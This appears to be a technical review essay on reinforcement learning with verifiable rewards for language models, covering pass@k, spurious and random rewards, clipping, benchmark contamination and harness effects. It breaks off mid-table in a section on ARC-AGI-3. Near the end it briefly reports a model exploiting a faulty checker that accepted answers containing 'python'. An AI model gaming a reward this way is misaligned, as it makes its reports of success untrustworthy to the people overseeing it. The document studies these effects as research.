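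*Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes what its authors call the first use of SAM in language-model post-training, and reports that SAM counteracts reinforcement learning's tendency to concentrate probability on fewer answers. Even if the benefit is real, flatness may not be the cause, because SAM also changes the size and direction of every update. A control run could test this by keeping the updates the same size but taking gradients at random nearby points instead of the worst one.

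## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Reinforcement learning can raise a language model's score through *elicitation*, which only makes existing abilities easier to bring out, or through *acquisition*, which gives the model new ones. This training tends to concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers, which is one reason to suspect elicitation.

### How a reward changes the model

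In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The next section covers whether scores can rise even when the rewards are incorrect.

Most of the experiments below used an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model generates a group of answers to each problem, and each answer receives an *advantage*:

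advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and the tokens in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

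Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show how closely a related algorithm resembles ordinary training. Each update amounts to next-token training on the model's own correct answers, with each problem weighted by the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct:

weight = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct is only about 0.16%. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start from something the model already does occasionally. This doesn't prove that it only brings out existing abilities, because what a model learns from problems it can sometimes solve may help it with problems it could never solve before.

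### What pass@k can show

Ordinary accuracy misses abilities that a model uses only rarely, so researchers also measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, they draw n answers, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

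C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, one of them correct, and k = 5, pass@k is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Putting the observed rate of 1 in 10 into the simpler formula would give 41%. The simpler formula underestimates pass@k on average, while this estimator is unbiased.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts (k = 256). On the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 1,000 possible answers to each problem, a model that guesses at random has a 23% chance at k = 256 and a 64% chance at k = 1,024. A high pass@k can therefore reflect either latent ability or luck. To tell them apart, researchers can read the model's reasoning or use tasks where guessing almost never works, such as writing a program that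 has to pass many tests.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), allowing many attempts per problem (large values of k). Their main mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other researchers had already trained the RLVR versions of these models, using GRPO on school and competition mathematics. Yue and colleagues tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks and also compared them on programming and on questions about images.

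The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, chosen because they did especially well on the AIME, began with a lead of nearly 30 points but also fell behind eventually.

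An example with two problems shows how the lines can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and the other in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50% because the model no longer solves the second problem.

The base models' correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on GSM8K problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. At least one solution was properly reasoned for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems, and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On equally difficult AIME problems from 2024, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but base models given enough attempts also overtook trained ones on programming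 benchmarks, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and that it often narrows the range of problems they can solve at all. They contrast RLVR with distillation, which can give a model new ways of reasoning. Their evidence for the first conclusion is strong on the benchmarks they used. But these benchmarks test the kinds of mathematics and programming that pre-training data cover heavily, so reinforcement learning may have had little left to add.

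In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same crossing in newer 12- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not on every task. After the models were trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, their pass@1,024 fell on many mathematics benchmarks. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had rarely solved, its accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%.

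A gain in pass@k at large k doesn't prove that the model acquired a new ability either. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting strategies the model already has can raise pass@k as well as lower it. For example, if the model tries a working strategy once in 10,000 attempts, that strategy gives a pass@1,024 of about 10%. If training raises its use to once in 100 attempts, pass@1,024 rises to almost 100%, although the model has learned no new strategy.

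They also looked directly for new strategies, using a language model to classify the approach in the Qwen model's answers to each question, 16 from before training and 16 from after. On average, the trained model used fewer approaches per question, 2.66 compared with 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers took an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. In one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a binary search. But 16 answers are too few to show that an approach is new, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases.

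### How much of the answer changes?

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, had base models solve mathematics problems and recorded which token the trained version ranked highest at each position. In four pairs of models, the top-ranked tokens differed at only about 1 to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain how to continue. At those positions, the trained model's top token ranked around second in the base model on average. The paper says that the trained model's top token was never outside the base model's top five, but its own results show exceptions at 0.01 to 0.12% of positions.

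Akgül and colleagues then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which they take as evidence that these few tokens cause the whole gain. But the exact match was almost guaranteed. Both models always picked their most probable token, so these substitutions simply reproduce the trained model's answer. A more informative version of the test used the trained model's choice only where the base model was uncertain. Accuracy then matched the trained model's in one pair, came close in another and improved considerably in the other two.

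Small changes to individual tokens can also add up to a solution that the base model would be very unlikely to produce. If training changes 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer, it changes 20 tokens. If the base model gives the right choice a 20% probability at each of those points, it will get all 20 right about once in 95 trillion attempts. So the finding that the trained model promotes tokens the base model already ranked highly doesn't show that the base model could produce the complete solution.

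Akgül and colleagues' strongest evidence that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities is ReasonMaxxer, a training method that doesn't use the usual reinforcement learning loop. It collects a few hundred answers from the base model, keeps only problems the model solved in some attempts and failed in others, and finds the tokens where the model was uncertain. It then makes those tokens more probable if they led to correct answers and less probable if they led to wrong ones. They report that ReasonMaxxer matched or beat full reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks, using tens of problems and about a thousandth of the training cost.

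ReasonMaxxer still learns from checked answers, so it removes less of reinforcement learning than its description suggests. It removes the repeated generation of new answers as the model improves, so the model can't build one discovery on another. A single batch of the base model's own answers was enough, which is good evidence that the models already had most of the abilities they needed on these benchmarks.

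### Combining known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a task that could not have appeared in the model's pre-training data. They wrote 25 text-changing functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts marks around every letter, so applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "ab" and then "«a»«b»".

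The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. The model saw the definitions only while it generated worked solutions. They removed the definitions before fine-tuning it on the correct ones, so the model had to remember what each function name meant. They then trained it further on problems that used some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

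Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy on combinations of three or more stayed near zero. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two raised accuracy on unseen combinations of three from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%, though the model had never trained on problems that long.

For comparison, Yuan and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning, which is next-token training on correct solutions to the same problems. It reached about 15% on unseen combinations of two functions, while reinforcement learning reached 64%. On combinations of three, it never exceeded 2.6%. The choice of problems can't explain the difference, but reinforcement learning also learned from wrong answers and generated new answers after every update. Song and colleagues show that a reinforcement learning update can be equivalent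 to next-token training on correct answers from the current model, so generating new answers may matter more than the formula for the update.

The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills, but had practised combinations only on strings, solved 35% of the problems at the third level of difficulty. This suggests it had learned something general about working through a problem in stages. It also ignored or misread the combination less often, and more than half of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

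Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues' result is partly a "reranking illusion". A benchmark average mixes problems the base model can already solve, where reinforcement learning only improves reliability, with harder problems, where training might add an ability. In their task, the advantage from training shrank at large k on easy problems but remained large on hard ones.

Two studies with other synthetic tasks support them. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the earlier version rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then levelled off. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and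 Arora (2025) tracked the structure of solutions to Countdown as their models learned to handle more numbers and unfamiliar arrangements of operations. The models mastered shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones, and kept failing on some of the latter. Learning to write longer answers would not alone explain that order.

Other results show that a model doesn't learn to combine skills just because it has them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each to above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that needed two together. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained on single functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a more direct conflict. Its model knew the separate steps of an arithmetic task, but reinforcement learning that included problems of three to five parts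 improved it only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems.

The starting models may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues used a general chat model whose training data almost certainly included a lot of code with nested functions, and they trained it on the shortest combinations, which it could already sometimes solve. In *Select and Improve*, a model with no training in combining steps had to start with combinations of at least three parts, so it may never have produced a correct answer for the algorithm to reinforce.

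### When all the training data are known

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested the effect of the starting model by controlling everything it had learned. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems. A program generated each problem from a graph of quantities that depended on one another, then turned the graph into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo. The number of operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if the result and every intermediate step were right, so lucky guesses could not raise pass@128.

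The researchers pre-trained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The researchers then applied GRPO to copies of this model, using a different range of problem difficulty for each copy.

On problems within the pre-training range, reinforcement learning raised accuracy with one attempt but never raised pass@128, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues saw. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42%, but it rose reliably only when training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which Zhang and colleagues call the edge of the model's competence. Training on these problems also helped with harder ones of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model usually could not solve. That is hard to describe as elicitation, unless the word covers anything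 a model can build from operations it already knows.

They also tested transfer to a new context, meaning a different kind of story with the same underlying arithmetic. Pre-training included problems of up to 20 operations in a familiar context, but only two-operation problems in the new one. During reinforcement learning, half the problems came from the new context. Reinforcement learning did not produce transfer when the new context had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data. When it had made up 1%, the model improved even on 20-operation problems. Across these tests, pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

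The 1% figure may not apply to other models. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million, and the experiment doesn't show whether the proportion or the amount matters. A model pre-trained on trillions of tokens could be trained on 100 million tokens about a topic that makes up far less than 1% of its data.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues added mid-training on problems near the edge of the model's competence. With total compute held fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Someone who compared the model only before and after reinforcement learning would credit that stage with a gain that depended partly on the earlier mid-training. Because the two stages interact, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

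### Amplifying, composing and acquiring

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question can't be answered without specifying the starting model and the task. He proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning begins: how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts, and how well it performs each step when it doesn't have to choose or connect the steps itself. The second score is the model's accuracy on its weakest step, so a model that performs three steps with 99%, 98% and 10% accuracy scores 10%.

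- If the model performs the steps well and sometimes solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning can *amplify* those solutions.
- If it performs the steps well but almost never solves the whole problem, it has to learn to *compose* them.
- If it lacks some of the steps, it has to *acquire* them, probably through mid-training or fine-tuning.

Qu tested this on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. He fine-tuned copies of each model on different mixtures of single operations and combinations, then gave every copy the same reinforcement learning. The table shows results for two of the models on 150 new combinations, before and after reinforcement learning.

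| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 | Gemma-3-1B, pass@1 | Gemma-3-1B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 2.0% → 24.2% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |
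| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 98.7% → 99.8% |

In the third row, both models performed F and G almost perfectly but solved none of the test combinations before reinforcement learning. Qwen3 did not improve with training, while Gemma went on to solve nearly half. Qu checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

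A pass@k of zero is therefore limited evidence that a model lacks an ability. Gemma failed all 64 attempts at every test problem, which would usually be taken to mean it lacked the ability, but a short run of reinforcement learning without demonstrations brought the ability out. If the skill had been dangerous, a test of the base model would have been falsely reassuring.

The second row shows a problem with Qu's other measurement. These models had been trained on G only within combinations and almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, but they could use it within a longer solution and improved with reinforcement learning. Testing steps separately can therefore miss a skill that the model has. Qu acknowledges he hasn't shown that measuring steps predicts anything that measuring complete solutions doesn't. His results do support the claim that reinforcement learning needs some success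 within the model's reach to start from. His distinction between composing and acquiring is useful for describing the studies but less reliable for predicting their results.

This view resolves much of the disagreement between Yue and Yuan and their colleagues, because Yue's group mostly studied amplification and Yuan's mostly studied composition. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a new combination of known steps counts as a new ability, or whether the steps themselves must be new. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning teaching a model a step it had no experience of.

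### Do the results hold outside synthetic tasks?

Tool use gives agents another opportunity for composition, because an agent's next step can depend on what it has just found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measured pass@(k, T), the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts with up to T rounds of tool use per attempt. For instance, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director and then the nationality, which it can't do when T is 1, however many attempts it gets.

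One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to answer questions with a search tool through GRPO on 200 problems, and another learned through fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same problems. The table shows how many of 100 questions of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts. They could search for up to five rounds on questions that allowed it.

| Type of question | Before training | Expert solutions | Reinforcement learning |
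|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the gap between the reinforcement-trained model and the original widened as k grew, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, specifically on tasks that require dependent steps.

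The counts are too small to support that conclusion. Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one on the dependent searches. If it had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. It also gained five and lost one on the independent searches, so the results don't show that the benefit is specific to dependent steps. A model that fails a question 64 times may still be able to answer it, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 about 53% of the time.

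The evidence from comparing the two training methods is stronger. On the dependent searches, the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model never solved, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the reinforcement-trained model never did. Zhai and colleagues credit the agent's own exploration. However, the fine-tuned model also learned from an expert's solutions instead of its own, and imitating an unfamiliar style might itself hurt performance. Yuan and colleagues' rejection fine-tuning is a better control for this because it used solutions the model had written.

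Zhai and colleagues swapped policies between the models to find out where the gain came from. Such a swap lets one model do part of the task and another do the rest. If the trained model does better even with the untrained model's searches, that gain can't come from better searching. They conclude that the improvement came mainly from how the agent used the information it found, and that reinforcement learning had shifted the model towards strategies it already had. Their account of the mechanism is close to Yue and colleagues', even though they describe the outcome as an expanded ability.

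*Composition-RL* (2026) gives some evidence from larger models and ordinary mathematics. It joins pairs of existing problems so that the second needs the answer to the first, and trains models on these pairs with reinforcement learning. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78% and 58%. Practice at combining problems therefore generalises to longer chains in these models too. But the models trained on separate problems already solved many of the chains, so training on pairs could have amplified an existing ability rather than created a new one.

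The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning builds new combinations of skills comes from models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on tasks with a few exact steps and answers that a program can check. Researchers chose these conditions because they needed to know what the model had already learned. Proofs, software projects and scientific work rarely divide into such exact steps, and a large model may have seen partial examples of almost any combination during pre-training. Amplifying existing abilities could therefore account for more of the gain in large models than in small ones, because large models have more abilities to start with.

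Longer training could instead increase the range of problems a model can solve. If learning to solve two-part problems lets a model occasionally solve three-part ones, further training can build on those successes. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing new problems at the edge of the model's competence as it improves. Many of the trained models that Yue and colleagues tested had practised on a fixed set of problems, which gives less opportunity for such progress. Cheng and colleagues cite one report that prolonged training does increase the range.

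The order of training stages also matters. Qu describes 2026 work by Bansal and colleagues that applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from partway through pre-training. This could improve both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k at larger k, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mostly concentrated probability on answers the model could already produce. A result from one sequence of stages may therefore not hold for another, even with the same base model and reward.

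## Is the reward what produces the gain in reinforcement learning?

The natural explanation for a gain from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is that rewarding correct answers trains the model to produce more of them. A placebo control can test this by keeping the problems, the model's own answers and the algorithm the same, but assigning rewards by coin toss instead of by checking the answers. If the explanation is right, the model should not improve when the rewards are random.

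Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| An answer earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 |
| it matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
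| it matched a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put anything in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The gain can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers happening to be right, because most of the answers GRPO penalised would then have been right too. Rewarding answers at random 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of the time eventually gave similar gains. At 0.1%, with 16 answers per problem, only about one problem in 63 would have had a rewarded answer.

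Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved much less on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's training data. Correct rewards clearly helped more there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Since the exam has 30 problems, 4.5 points is less than one and a half problems.

### Habits that training can amplify

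Shao and colleagues propose that the algorithm strengthened useful behaviors the model already had, whatever the reward. The behavior they studied most was writing Python code while solving a problem. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

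They then induced the habit directly by making every answer begin with a promise to use Python. This raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, so the habit can produce a gain of roughly this size. The same opening made the Llama and OLMo models less accurate.

When answers containing Python could no longer earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have added only about 10 points to overall accuracy. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also reduced bad habits such as repetition.

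To explain how a random reward could strengthen a habit, they point to *clipping*, a safeguard that limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. It works as follows:

1. When the model generates an answer, the training program records the probability of each token.
2. The program uses the batch for several updates. Before each one, it divides the token's current probability by the recorded one.
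3. If this ratio is above 1.2, a rewarded answer can't push the token's probability any higher. If it is below 0.8, a penalised answer can't push it any lower.
4. Pushes back towards the recorded probability still count.

With random rewards, updates that raise a token's probability and updates that lower it cancel on average while the ratio of its new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only the updates that lower the probability remain, and below 0.8, only those that raise it.

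Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. For a token with a recorded probability of 0.85, clipping would favour lowering the probability only if it exceeded 1.02, which is impossible, but favours raising it if it falls below 0.68. For a token recorded at 0.02, clipping favours lowering the probability as soon as it passes 0.024. Unlikely tokens therefore have little room to become more likely, and the model concentrates on what it already tends to do. That helps only if what it tends to do produces correct answers. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

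When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. But two of their three ways of removing it also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third switched clipping off directly, and its results varied greatly with the random seed. Some runs improved a lot. The first version of their paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work, while the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

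In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment several times with the same main settings and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on clipping.

They also calculated that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping can't provide a useful signal. That argument is weaker, because with random rewards the ordinary signal is noise that averages to zero, while a small bias from clipping can add up over hundreds of updates.

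### Did the model remember the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's pre-training data had included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problems.

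This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show that contamination caused the gain from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which disappeared as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

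The comparison changes the task as well as the contamination. Writing code that the model can't run may help less with long decimal calculations than with competition problems, so Shao and colleagues' explanation could also predict that random rewards would fail. The rewards also differed in form. Because a correct-or-incorrect reward almost never gave credit for these decimal answers, Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close ones, but the random reward was still 0 or 1. Shuffling the partial-credit scores among the answers would have made a fairer placebo, and contamination could have been tested more fairly with new competition problems.

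The contamination and clipping explanations are also compatible. Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers, since these answers consist of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The two groups disagree mainly about whether training amplifies memorised answers or ways of working through problems.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the network. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text, including the problems. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. Yan and colleagues traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20, and tested this by restoring those layers' original MLP weights in the trained model. Accuracy on MATH-500 questions they considered leaked fell from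 98% to 86%, while accuracy on a comparison set hardly changed. Increasing the activity of ten neurons in layer 18 raised accuracy on the contaminated tests by 4.4%, and reducing it lowered accuracy by 3.8%. Neither change had a consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

These interventions show that the layers contribute to the new correct answers. They are weaker evidence that the answers come from memory, because Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Better use of code or a better answer format would also turn wrong answers into right ones. The original model also answered 78% of the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions correctly in the later experiment, so many of its earlier failures may have come from chance or from how the researchers ran the test.

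Yan and colleagues' choice of MinervaMath as a second contaminated test is also doubtful, because Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its problems when given the first 60% of the text. Yan and colleagues limit their claim to the Qwen2.5 family, but even to support that claim, they would need to select leaked questions with a test of memory that doesn't depend on the training result.

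### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination isn't needed either, because they saw similar gains in a Llama model that had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards, then dropped sharply when training became unstable. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, did not gain as much. They conclude that random rewards help models that are already strong on the problems.

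The experiment shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The comparison with the smaller Qwen model is more useful because it suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the effect.

Their theory doesn't explain the gain. It measures how much of the advantage that correct answers should receive is lost when rewards are random. If c of 16 answers are correct, the average loss is

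c × (16 − c) / 16

This loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so Chen and colleagues say that stronger models suffer less damage. But the same formula gives the total advantage that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards remove all of it on average, for strong and weak models alike. The theory may explain why training is steadier in strong models, but their improvement must have another cause.

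### Prompts, formats and weak baselines

Part of the gain may come from recovering accuracy that the model lost to the prompt's format, rather than from getting better at mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower when the question came inside the official chat template, the standard text that marks a message as part of a conversation. The base models had not learned to use this template. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it already had without the template.

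Prompts with no useful content can have a similar effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, like those in their paper, the prompt raised the score almost as much as training on random rewards did.

The checker can also make a model look less able than it is. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the method of extracting the final answer can by itself shift MATH benchmark scores by up to 10 points. One rule-based checker wrongly rejected about a tenth of correct answers on MATH-500. So a model that learns to write answers in the expected form will score higher without solving any more problems.

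Weak baselines are a problem in reinforcement learning too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 75.9% on MATH-500, a gain of 71 points. Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6% before any reinforcement learning. From that baseline, the gain would be 34 points, so about half of the reported improvement could come from how the model was first tested.

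Small tests add random variation. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of the AIME's 30 problems, its score on a single attempt at the exam has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Averaging eight attempts, as Shao and colleagues did, reduces this to about 3 points but doesn't remove the differences between training runs, which were large in the unclipped experiments by both Shao's and Chen's groups. Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues address pitfalls of this kind in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). A single run with each reward is therefore weak evidence for small differences between rewards, though a 21-point gap on 500 problems is unlikely to come from answer sampling alone.

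### When the reward does matter

The coin-toss result covers one family of models on mostly older benchmarks. It means that a 20-point gain by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 isn't enough to conclude that the model learned from correct rewards. But the result doesn't show that correct rewards have no effect, even in that model.

The 7.7-point difference between the gains from correct rewards (29.1) and random rewards (21.4) also doesn't measure how much correctness contributed, because the two rewards seem to have produced much of their gains in different ways. With random rewards, the model wrote more and more code. With correct rewards, it did so at first, then moved away from code as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. After 150 steps, it used code in only 47% of its answers, fewer than before training, and its accuracy had reached 78.2%. As with redundant components in an ablation,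 the gain from random rewards doesn't show that correctness had no effect when it was rewarded.

Other experiments show models learning what the reward favours. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. In another, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with accurate rewards. When they reversed half, it failed to learn. With 40% reversed, the rewards still favour correct answers on average, but with half reversed they give no information about which answers are correct. Tolerating noisy rewards is therefore different from learning without that information.

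Gupta and Joshi review studies published up to September 2026 and do not settle what causes the random-reward gains. They list clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations, and note that the supporting studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They find agreement that a model's existing tendencies can outweigh the reward, and that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

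Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the wider evidence has the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report results with random and format rewards, use more than one model family, and test on problems newer than the model. Researchers could separate the explanations by training several models on random rewards, with and without clipping, over many seeds. Each model would start from its best prompt and be tested on both old and new competition problems.

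## What can be attributed in frontier models whose training is secret?

Researchers could test random rewards on Qwen because Alibaba had published the model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights, training data, training recipe and amount of training compute of their leading models private. Outsiders can only send these models inputs and study the outputs, though they can vary the prompt, the number of attempts, the inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering) and the harness (the software that supplies tools and memory during a test).

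Outsiders can run controlled experiments on test conditions by changing one condition and keeping the model fixed. To study the effects of training, they have to compare finished models that differ in many ways at once, or rely on what developers report.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

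The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses differ in what the model retains. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
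|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
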